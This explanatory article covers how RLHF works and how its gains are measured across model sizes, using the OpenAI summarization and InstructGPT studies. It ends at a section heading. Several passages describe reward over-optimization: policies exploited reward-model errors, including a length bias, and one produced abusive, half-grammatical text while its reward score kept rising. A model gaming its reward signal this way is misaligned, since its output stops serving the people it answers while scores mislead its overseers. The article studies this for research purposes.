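# How much RLHF improves human ratings of language models of different sizes

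## How RLHF works and how its gain is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their picks. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, and it became widely known in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with it.

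Few researchers doubt that people tend to prefer a model's answers after RLHF, but they disagree about how the improvement depends on the model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values set during training). The main experiments cover models from 13 million to 175 billion parameters and seem to support incompatible conclusions. Part of the conflict is real, but part arises because different papers measure "improvement" against different baselines and on different scales. This section therefore explains the measurement as well as the training.

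### The three steps

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, and this task doesn't favour answering a question over rambling on. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a model with 405 billion parameters that has only been pretrained continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by governors, senators and stray calendar entries. A model of the same size that has had further training gives his name and his dates in office, then stops.

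That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers, or demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them by the same next-token prediction as before. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two weaknesses of this method. It does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym, and it pushes the model to copy bad demonstrations along with good ones.

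The next step therefore asks people for comparisons. The SFT model writes several answers to a prompt, people say which they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict the choice. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score, in place of a next token. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Training then minimizes

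loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

Here y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l is the one they rejected. E is the average over all recorded comparisons, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13.

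The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only when compared with another from the same reward model. Researchers therefore have to set the zero point by convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of human-written summaries. Comparisons can also come from ranking more than two answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank four to nine answers at a time in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the loss averages over them.

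In the last step the SFT model becomes the policy, which is reinforcement learning's word for whatever chooses the actions. The action here is a whole answer. The policy writes one, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in most of the relevant studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads the answers at this stage, and that is a danger as well as a saving. The reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and a policy in pursuit of its score can wander into text where the score is wrong. So the full reward subtracts a charge for wandering:

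R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y in reply to x, π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called the KL penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer must score 0.23 points higher to offset the penalty. Since a language model writes one token at a time, implementations apply the penalty token by token, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains.

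According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty serves two purposes. It keeps the policy exploring, so that it does not collapse onto one style of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. When the answers drift too far from those, the result is over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

RLHF recipes differ at every step. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used no demonstrations and started their policies from a "context-distilled" model, which is trained to behave without a prompt much as the raw model behaves after a prompt full of helpful dialogues. They set the KL coefficient at 0.001, so low that they suspected the penalty might be unnecessary. Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty and, in their main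 models, mixed pretraining text into the PPO updates to protect benchmark performance.

Developers of production systems now keep updating the preference data and reward models, so RLHF is seldom a single pass, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Lambert counts RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A current product's appeal to users is therefore poor evidence of what RLHF itself contributes. Experiments that compare models of several sizes before and after RLHF are much better evidence, even when they are old.

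### Win rates and Elo scores

The simplest measure of a gain is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to a competing one. Studies choose different opponents. Stiennon and colleagues compare each model's summaries with summaries that people wrote. Ouyang and colleagues compare each model with their largest SFT model, which they picked because its performance was near the middle of the models they compared. Bai and colleagues have crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose between their replies at every turn. The researchers then fit a single set of Elo scores to all the win rates.

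Elo scores come from chess. Each model gets one number, and the difference between two numbers gives the odds that a judge prefers one model to the other. By convention a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If d is one's own score minus the opponent's, and p is the win rate, then

p / (1 − p) = 10^(d/400)

Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), and solving for d gives d = 400 × log₁₀( p / (1 − p) ).

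Bai and colleagues print the first of these as 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), with no minus sign in the exponent. This is correct only if d is the other model's score minus the model's own; otherwise the formula would give the better model less than a 50% chance of winning a comparison. Their later formula for reward-model scores has the expected sign.

A win rate of 85% means odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.67 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 5.67 is 0.753, and multiplying that by 400 gives a difference of about 301 Elo. A win rate of 71% means odds of 2.45 to 1, or a difference of about 156 Elo.

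The formula has the same shape as the probability inside the reward-model loss, but with 10 in place of e and a different unit. One point of reward-model score should therefore equal 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo, the figure Bai and colleagues use. With this conversion, a researcher can predict human judges' choices from reward scores alone. However, the predictions are only as accurate as the reward model, and RLHF optimizes for high scores, including those the reward model gives by mistake.

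Elo has a large advantage over the win rate for comparing gains, because a win rate cannot pass 100% and so has less room to rise as a model improves. An extra 100 Elo multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.78 wherever the model starts. A model that won half of its comparisons goes from odds of 1 to 1.78, and its win rate rises from 50% to 64%. A model that already won 85% goes from odds of 5.67 to about 10.1, and its win rate rises only to 91%. The same Elo gain adds 14 percentage points in the first case and 6 in the second. In a plot of win rates against a weak opponent, large models will therefore appear to benefit less than small ones even if their Elo gains are equal.

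Converting win rates to Elo scores has two drawbacks. First, an error in the win rate changes the Elo score more when the win rate is near 100%. The range from 47% to 53% spans about 42 Elo points, while the range from 82% to 88% spans about 83. Second, giving each model a single score assumes that raters' preferences are consistent across pairings. If model A beats B 85% of the time and C 71% of the time, the scores place C about 145 points above B and predict that C beats B about 70% of the time. That prediction can be wrong if raters reward detail in one pairing and brevity in another.

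### Three quantities under one name

"The gain from RLHF" can refer to three quantities. The same-size gain over SFT compares an RLHF model with the SFT model it started from, so it isolates what the human comparisons and reinforcement learning add. The same-size gain over the raw pretrained model also includes the effect of the demonstrations used in SFT. The cross-size comparison is between a small RLHF model and a larger model without RLHF.

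These can move in different directions. The Elo scores in the following table are invented.

| Parameters | Raw model | After SFT | After RLHF | Gain over SFT | Gain over raw model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 100 | 340 | 240 | 340 |
| 10 billion | 60 | 220 | 420 | 200 | 360 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 320 | 480 | 160 | 380 |

The smallest RLHF model, rated 340, beats the largest raw model in 80% of comparisons and the largest SFT model in 53%. On that evidence, RLHF raises ratings more than a hundredfold increase in parameters does. In the same nine ratings, RLHF's gain over SFT falls from 240 to 160 as the models grow, so RLHF does less for large models. But the gain over the raw model rises from 340 to 380, so training on human data as a whole does more for them. The two gains move in opposite directions because, in this example, SFT helps the large model more than the small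 one and leaves less for RLHF to add.

Win rates would make the gains even harder to compare across model sizes. If a study measured every model in the table against the raw 1-billion-parameter model, RLHF would raise the smallest model's win rate from 50% to 88%, the middle one's from 59% to 92% and the largest one's from 64% to 94%. These gains of 38, 33 and 30 percentage points shrink as the models get larger, although the same gains measured in Elo grow.

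Comparing a small RLHF model with a large raw one needs care, because the result also depends on how much size alone raises the larger model's rating. In the table, a raw model with a hundred times as many parameters is rated only 100 Elo higher. If it were rated 400 higher, the large raw model would beat the small RLHF model, even though the small model's gain from RLHF would be the same.

Studies also use baselines that fall between the columns. Ouyang and colleagues include a raw model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Bai and colleagues use a context-distilled model, which behaves much like a raw model with a helpful prompt, so a gain over it is closer to a gain over a prompted raw model than over SFT.

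### Where the three views part

Three views of the matter are current:

1. Human feedback is worth more to raters than a large increase in parameters, so a small model with RLHF can beat a far larger one without it.
2. Large models benefit from RLHF, while small ones pay for it with a fall in benchmark performance, the "alignment tax".
3. Larger policies gain less than smaller ones when they all train against the same reward model.

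The measured gain from RLHF depends heavily on the comparison model. The claim that feedback outweighs size is about comparisons between models of different sizes, while the claim that gains shrink is about how much each policy improves on its own starting point. Both are true in the invented table. The alignment tax is measured by benchmark scores, so a small model could in principle get higher human ratings after RLHF and still answer fewer exam questions correctly.

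The studies also differ in their reward models. Stiennon and colleagues matched the reward model's size to the policy's. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout, far smaller than their largest policy. Bai and colleagues tried both arrangements, but almost all their comparison data came from the answers of 52-billion-parameter models, and a much smaller policy writes text unlike what a reward model trained on those answers has learned to score.

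The gain from RLHF also depends on the training recipe. RLHF adds less after a thorough SFT stage, and including pretraining text in the PPO updates may prevent a drop in the model's performance.

The measured gain also depends on the raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors who had passed a screening test, while Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers largely for the quality of their own writing. If two answers both look flawless to a rater, the choice between them is nearly random, and the win rate moves towards 50% even when one answer is better. Large models produce more such pairs, so a gain that appears to shrink with model size may reflect raters' limited ability to tell good answers apart.

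## The case that human feedback outweighs model size: summarization

The view that human feedback helps more than a large increase in parameters rests first on experiments with summaries. Summarization suits RLHF because no formula measures summary quality well, but a rater can check a summary against its source. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those from a supervised model ten times its size. The experiment grew out of an earlier one that had partly failed, and that failure explains much of the new design.

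### The smart copiers of 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran their main experiments with human labels on the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For summarization, they collected up to 60,000 labels, each recording which of four summaries a person picked as the best. They kept collecting labels while the policy trained, so that they could train the reward model on the kinds of summaries the policy had started to write.

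Raters preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own summaries 96% of the time, and to those of a supervised model of the same size 97% of the time. Taken at face value, a 97% win rate implies a gain of about 600 Elo over the supervised model.

The model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers". A baseline that reproduces the first three sentences of the post beat it in 55% of comparisons. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the copier's were accurate, compared with 8 of the supervised model's. But they had wanted the model to summarize rather than copy, and they suspected that some labelers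 were using copying as a quick test of accuracy.

The agreement figures support that suspicion. Choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, two of the researchers picked the same one 61% of the time, while a researcher and a hired labeler did so only 38% of the time, against 25% for random choice. (Those are the rates in the paper's table. Its main text puts agreement between researchers and labelers at 46%, which in the table is the rate between two labelers.)

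Continuous labelling had made quality control harder, because by the time the system flagged a careless worker, that worker's labels might already have shaped the reward model. The 2020 study therefore collected comparisons in large batches, retrained the reward model on everything gathered so far, trained a new policy and then collected again. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. Researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held video calls with them and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. The models were also larger than in 2019. In the discussion under *on learning to summarize*, a critique of the 2020 paper posted on LessWrong, one commenter credits the improvement over 2019 mainly to better labels and larger models. That seems right, although no experiment separates their effects.

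### The Reddit experiment

People who write long posts on Reddit often add a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues started with a public collection of about three million such posts and removed low-quality ones and those on topics a general reader wouldn't follow. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that raters wouldn't choose between summaries by length alone. That left 123,169 posts, of which they set aside about 5% for testing. They chose Reddit over the standard collection of news articles because copying the opening sentences of a news article already makes a very good summary.

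They compared three kinds of model:

- pretrained models with a few good summaries in the prompt as examples;
- supervised models, which had learned to imitate the Reddit authors' own summaries;
- RLHF models, which started from the supervised ones.

The reward model was trained on 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. The summaries could come from the current policy, the supervised model, the post's original author or various baselines. PPO then ran for a million episodes, and in each one the policy summarized a single post and the reward model scored the summary.

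PPO also needs a value function, a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished summary will earn. In this study it was always the same size as the policy and the reward model, so any difference between the 1.3B and 6.7B RLHF models mixes the effect of a larger policy with the effect of a better value function.

### A small model against a large one

Raters compared each model's summaries with reference summaries written by the posts' original authors. Stiennon and colleagues report the win rates of the small RLHF model and the large supervised model, and OpenAI reports the larger RLHF model's win rate. The Elo scores below are calculated from those win rates, with the reference summaries set at zero.

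| Model | Win rate against references | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, 6.7B | 70% | +147 |
| RLHF, 1.3B | 61% | +78 |
| Supervised, 13B | 43% | −49 |

The paper gives its remaining win rates only as points on a chart. The pretrained models score lowest, the supervised models score higher but below 50%, and both RLHF models score above 50%.

The 1.3B RLHF model is about 127 Elo above the 13B supervised model, so it would be expected to win about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. This prediction is based on separate comparisons of each model with a common opponent, and it assumes that a model's strength is the same against every opponent.

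The 2019 results allow a rough check of that assumption, because raters compared three summarizers in every pairing. On Reddit posts, the three-sentence baseline beat the copying model 55% of the time, and the copying model beat a third model, trained with both supervision and RLHF, 80% of the time. Elo arithmetic then predicts that the baseline should beat the third model 83% of the time, but it did so 75% of the time. On news articles, the prediction was 81% and the result was 85%. The method can therefore be off by several points in either direction. If it overestimated the small model's win rate by eight points, the small model would still win 59% of comparisons with a model ten times its size.

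How impressive a tenfold difference in parameters is depends on how much extra parameters were helping in the first place. The supervised models learned to imitate the same kind of summaries they were later compared with, so a perfect imitator of Reddit authors would be preferred about half the time. It could do a little better, because the researchers used each model's most likely words, which removed some of the randomness found in human writing. The 13B model was already close to that level, at 43%. Another tenfold increase might have brought it to 50%, but imitation was unlikely to get it to 61%. RLHF wasn't limited in this way, because the reward model can score a summary higher than anything the Reddit author wrote.

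### The same-size gain at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters

Determining whether RLHF does more for the larger model requires the win rates of the 1.3B and 6.7B supervised models, which the paper plots but does not print. If larger supervised models are at least as good as smaller ones, neither win rate exceeds the 13B supervised model's 43%. In that case, RLHF added at least 18 percentage points at 1.3B (127 Elo) and at least 27 points at 6.7B (196 Elo).

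Those figures are lower bounds, so they are not enough to determine which gain was larger. From 1.3B to 6.7B, the RLHF models improved by 9 points, or about 70 Elo. RLHF therefore helped the larger model more only if the supervised models improved by less than that over the same range. If the 6.7B supervised model won 43% of its comparisons, the two gains would be equal if the 1.3B supervised model won about 34%, measured in either percentage points or Elo. If it won less than that, RLHF helped the small model more.

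The gain at 6.7B was also large when raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. The 6.7B RLHF model's summaries received a 7 in 45% of cases, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit authors' own summaries. The RLHF models also scored higher on accuracy and coherence, but they gained most on coverage, which is how much of the important content a summary includes.

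Results at two model sizes can show that RLHF worked at both and that the larger RLHF model was better than the smaller, but not the shape of the trend, because two points fit a straight line as well as a gain that is levelling off. The larger model is also only five times the size of the smaller, whereas the claim that feedback outweighs size is usually made about much larger differences. Later replications with open models add more sizes.

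Chance differences between training runs also make the results harder to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off some of their charts because they had no estimate of this variation, which they thought was the largest source of uncertainty. In one of their comparisons on Reddit posts, a model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. It is more likely that one run happened to turn out worse than that the extra labels did harm. If the 2020 runs varied nearly as much, a 9-point difference between two of them would be weak evidence about the effect of model size. The better data used in 2020 probably made training more consistent, but one run at each size is too few to show by how much.

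### What the larger reward model contributes

Part of the improvement from 61% to 70% must come from the reward model, because it grew along with the policy. To measure this effect separately, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and tested how often each correctly predicted human choices outside its training data. Doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons by about 1.1.

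Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters is about 2.4 doublings, which should raise the reward model's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Getting the same improvement from data alone would take nearly four doublings, or about fifteen times as many comparisons, if the trend held that far beyond the tested range. A larger network learns more from the same human labels, so feedback and size are not pure alternatives, even in the experiment that seems to set them against each other.

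Two other tests show where the larger reward model is more accurate. In the first, people made small improvements to existing summaries. The 1.3B model scored the improved version higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7B model 82.8%, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. In the second, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary. The 1.3B model scored the correct version higher 92.9% of the time and the 6.7B model 97.2%, so the smaller model made about two and a half times as many mistakes.

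A more accurate reward model is still only a proxy for human judgment. OpenAI trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had people judge the summaries, which improved at first and then got worse. In an extreme case, the policy responded to a question about taking up gymnastics with abusive, half-grammatical text about procrastination. The best policies had a predicted reward similar to that of the top 1% of reference summaries. The policies with win rates of 61% and 70% were optimized far less than the extreme one.

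### News articles

To test whether the models trained on Reddit posts had learned only what raters like in Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues ran them, without further training, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. These articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style. The RLHF models' summaries had only about half as many tokens as those of models trained on news, which makes direct comparison awkward, so raters scored each summary from 1 to 7.

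The RLHF models clearly outscored both the pretrained models and the models that had learned only to imitate Reddit summaries. The 6.7B RLHF model did almost as well as a 6.7B supervised model trained on the news summaries. According to OpenAI, raters scored the RLHF model's summaries above human-written news summaries of the same length.

Size also mattered for transfer, at least in the reward models. Given two summaries of a news article, the 1.3B reward model agreed with a rater's choice 62.4% of the time and the 6.7B reward model 66.5%. Two raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the larger model, though trained only on Reddit comparisons, predicted a rater's choice almost as well as another rater would have. The smaller model scored about four points lower than the larger one, close to the difference expected from the scaling figures.

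A reviewer of the paper's NeurIPS conference version, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), pointed out that the first three sentences of a news article scored between half a point and a full point higher than the model's summaries. The transfer to news is good evidence that RLHF taught the model something general about summaries, but it does not show that the results were the best available.

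### How much of the gain is length

Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RLHF models wrote summaries close to the maximum length allowed, so their higher ratings might have reflected length rather than quality. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts a rater's choice from which model wrote the summary and the logarithm of the ratio of its length to the reference's. They then used the regression to estimate each model's win rate against the reference at equal length. The 6.7B RLHF model's win rate fell from 70% to about 65%, and length differences explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised learning at that size.

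The two figures are consistent only if the correction also raises the supervised model's score. A third of the 27-point gap is 9 points. The correction lowers the RLHF model's score by 5 points, so it must raise the supervised model's by 4. If the same corrections apply to the comparison between a small RLHF model and a large supervised one, 61% against 43% becomes about 56% against 47%. The small model's lead falls from 127 to roughly 63 Elo, and the share of direct comparisons it would win falls from 67% to 59%. This is only an estimate, since it applies corrections measured at 6.7B to models of other sizes, but it suggests that about half of the small model's lead could be due to length.

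The correction for length arguably removes too much. The instructions allowed up to 48 tokens, and a summary that uses the space for another important fact is better. Since the RLHF models improved most on coverage, some of what the regression attributes to length is probably content that raters were right to value. When the researchers compared summaries within narrow length ranges, the 6.7B RLHF model was ahead of both the supervised model and the references in every range.

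The reward model, however, favored longer summaries more strongly than the raters did. When a small edit made to improve a summary also shortened it, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time. Training a policy to maximize this reward therefore gave it a stronger incentive to write long summaries than the raters' preferences warranted.

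### Trained by the raters, judged by the raters

The people who judged the final summaries also supplied the comparisons that trained the reward model. *On learning to summarize* likens this to testing a model on its own training data, because a model tuned to certain people's judgments will please those people more than one not trained on those judgments. Ziegler and colleagues had already called such an evaluation "perilous", and their own 96% result is an example of the problem.

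In the 2020 study, a labeler and a researcher comparing two summaries chose the same one 77% of the time (give or take 2 points), and two researchers did so 73% of the time (give or take 4). Chance would give 50%. In the comparisons behind the main result, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with one another equally often. Labelers therefore agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, which was far from true in 2019. If the RLHF models were exploiting a quirk of the raters, the researchers shared that quirk.

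This agreement largely removes the worry that the raters were careless or eccentric. But the researchers had written the instructions and trained the raters to agree with them, so the agreement is weak evidence that a Reddit user would make the same choices. This problem matters more for the cross-size comparison than for the comparison between the two RLHF models. Both RLHF models had learned from these raters, while the 13B supervised model had learned from Reddit authors who had never heard of the instructions, and it could not have learned what the raters wanted just by having more parameters.

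### The supervised model that nobody trained

Stiennon and colleagues did not pay people to write summaries in the same quantity and with the same care as they did for comparing them, so they could not test RLHF against a supervised model trained on such summaries, which would have been the natural baseline. They acknowledge this and give cost as the reason. The comparisons alone had taken thousands of hours of labelers' time, and a fair baseline would have needed a similar amount again.

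Conference reviewers also asked for more comparisons with other summarization systems, including PEGASUS. The paper responds in its appendix that PEGASUS had about 500 million parameters and that human judges had rated its summaries of very similar Reddit data below the references. That makes it unlikely that an existing supervised system would have matched the RLHF models, but it doesn't show how well a 13B model could perform if fine-tuned on demonstrations written by trained contractors.

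One reviewer asked whether human judgments were necessary, since a model could be trained to maximize ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. The human comparisons contained information that the references did not. The researchers generated many summaries of each post and used either ROUGE or the reward model to select the best one. Quality stopped improving sooner when they selected by ROUGE, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models and about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from the RLHF model.

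OpenAI concluded that, for a specific task, human feedback is more cost-effective than scaling up. That is plausible if only computing is counted, because reinforcement learning for the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and most of the computing for a larger model goes into pretraining. But the estimate leaves out the labelers' hours, which could have gone into a better supervised baseline. The experiment shows that a 1.3B model trained with careful human comparisons beats a 13B model trained on summaries that Reddit users wrote quickly. Separating the effect of the comparisons from the effect of using careful labelers would require a supervised model trained on demonstrations of equal quality.

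## The case that human feedback outweighs model size: InstructGPT

In the summarization study, the supervised models learned from Reddit users, while the RLHF models also learned from paid and trained labelers. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues removed part of that difference by having the same team of contractors write demonstrations and rank answers. They also widened the task from summaries to the prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and called the trained models InstructGPT. Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and this became the best-known evidence that human feedback matters more than size.

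### The people, the prompts and the models

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. To screen candidates, the researchers had them flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate requests. They looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. To save money, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each.

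Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. Many of those customers were using an early InstructGPT that had learned from demonstrations alone. Labelers had to write the training prompts for that early model because GPT-3 users rarely typed plain instructions. The researchers took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer and tested the models only on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Of the customers' requests, 45.6% were for new text such as stories or advertisements, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were for brainstorming and 4.2% were for summaries.

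| Training step | What people supplied | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | Rankings of four to nine answers | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| PPO | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The policies, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all trained against the same 6B reward model, each with a 6B value function. A 175B reward model might have predicted the rankings better, but its training was unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function, and PPO would have needed much more compute. In early trials, 6B reward models produced equally good policies. Using the same reward model and value function size for every policy, unlike in the summarization study, also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

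Labelers compared five kinds of model at each size:

- raw GPT-3;
- GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a prefix of worked examples that puts it into "an instruction-following mode";
- the SFT model;
- a model trained with PPO;
- PPO-ptx, which mixes pretraining text into PPO and is what the paper means by InstructGPT.

Human raters compared every model's outputs with those of the 175B SFT model. Because that model's performance is middling, most win rates stay away from 0% and 100%, where Elo scores are least precise.

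Labelers were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. InstructGPT was therefore judged by somewhat different criteria from those used to train its reward model.

### Prompting, demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Raw GPT-3 did worst. It did better with a good prompt, better still after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and best after PPO. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at all three sizes, and adding pretraining text to PPO (PPO-ptx) made little difference to their choices. The paper shows the win rates at each size only on a chart, but its text gives enough of them at 175B to divide the gain roughly into parts. The Elo leads below are calculated from those win rates, and their ranges from the margins of error.

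| Opponent of 175B InstructGPT | InstructGPT's win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 301 (263 to 346) |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% | 156 (123 to 191) |
| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% | 176 (159 to 195) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | 220 (182 to 263) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | 230 (191 to 275) |

FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks with instructions attached, and OpenAI fine-tuned 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. The paper's introduction gives the 73.4% figure without a model size. It almost certainly belongs to the 175B model, since the FLAN and T0 models in the same sentence are that size. The conference version's introduction omits the figure.

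Adding the prompt to GPT-3 narrows its gap with InstructGPT from 301 points to 156, a gain of 145. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations instead narrows the gap to 176, a gain of 125, and PPO adds the remaining 176, or 58% of the total. But this subtraction puts the SFT model 20 points below prompted GPT-3, whereas the paper reports that the SFT model was better. The margins of error are wide enough to reverse the order, but not to put the SFT model far ahead.

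The FLAN and T0 results suggest that demonstrations did much more. Labelers gave these models quality scores comparable to those of prompted GPT-3, and the models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of their comparisons with the SFT model. (The paper calls them "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which understates the gap.) If prompted GPT-3 would have done about as badly, demonstrations add about 160 Elo more than a prompt does. The gains are then 145 Elo from prompting, a further 160 from demonstrations and 176 from PPO, or 37% of the total. That total, about 480 Elo, predicts that InstructGPT would beat raw GPT-3 94% of the time, but it did so 85% of the time.

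The two estimates disagree because the labelers' choices do not fit a single Elo scale. Win rates against the SFT model imply that InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88%, but in direct comparisons it won 78% and 79%. At 175B, PPO therefore accounted for somewhere between two fifths and three fifths of the gain over raw GPT-3, and demonstrations accounted for the rest. A good prompt alone could have produced at least half of the gain from demonstrations.

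Even PPO's share includes effects other than reinforcement learning. The SFT model that labelers judged was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while PPO started from a different model, trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. Labelers also wrote 89% of the prompts used for the demonstrations, but PPO trained only on customers' prompts, which the main test also used. A supervised model trained on 31,000 demonstrations for customers' prompts might have come closer to InstructGPT.

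Answer length could account for another part. Half of the demonstrations on labelers' own prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, so the SFT model learned largely from very short answers. The evaluation instructions told labelers to mark down rambling, but the paper doesn't correct for length as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. The researchers also chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, so this baseline had already benefited a little from the human comparisons, which makes the gain from RLHF look smaller.

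The 1.3B InstructGPT did better than the prompted 175B GPT-3, which was itself about 145 Elo above raw 175B GPT-3. If raw GPT-3 was no better at 1.3B than at 175B, human feedback added at least 145 Elo at 1.3B. The gain at 175B was 301 Elo. Either size could have gained more, or the gains could have been equal, because 145 is only a minimum and depends on the same imperfect Elo arithmetic. At 6B, the text supports only the order of the models.

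The researchers also tuned the smaller policies more carefully. They tried learning rates over a tenfold range for 1.3B and 6B, but had the resources to try only two for 175B. They chose the batch size and the length of training based on experiments at 1.3B. If these settings suited the largest policy less well, the study understates what RLHF can do for large models.

### The hundredfold claim

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes language models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase". They infer that investment in aligning existing models was, at the time, more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of tasks their customers had. The argument can be set out in five steps:

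1. Labelers prefer the answers of 1.3B InstructGPT to those of 175B GPT-3, with or without a few-shot prompt.
2. Labelers' preferences show which answers help OpenAI's customers.
3. Human feedback therefore improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did.
4. Human feedback costs far less than pretraining a large model.
5. Human feedback was therefore the better investment.

The move from a preference between two models to a claim about two improvements looks suspicious, but it is valid. Write R for the rating of a raw model and I for the rating of an InstructGPT model, with the size in brackets. The experiment found that

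I(1.3B) > R(175B)

Subtracting the rating of the small raw model from both sides gives

I(1.3B) − R(1.3B) > R(175B) − R(1.3B)

The left side is the improvement from adding human feedback to the small model, and the right side is the improvement from giving raw GPT-3 135 times as many parameters. Human feedback therefore raised the small model's ratings more than the increase in size did.

The right side concerns only raw models, which may waste much of their extra ability on text that nobody asked for. A harder test would compare 1.3B InstructGPT with the 175B SFT model, which has also learned to follow instructions. The chart includes that comparison, since every model was rated against the 175B SFT model, but the paper does not claim that the small model won. In summarization, a 1.3B RLHF model did beat a 13B supervised one, but the difference in size was tenfold.

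The left side is the combined gain from demonstrations and comparisons, and the paper gives no number for how much PPO alone added at 1.3B.

### A trained assistant against a text predictor

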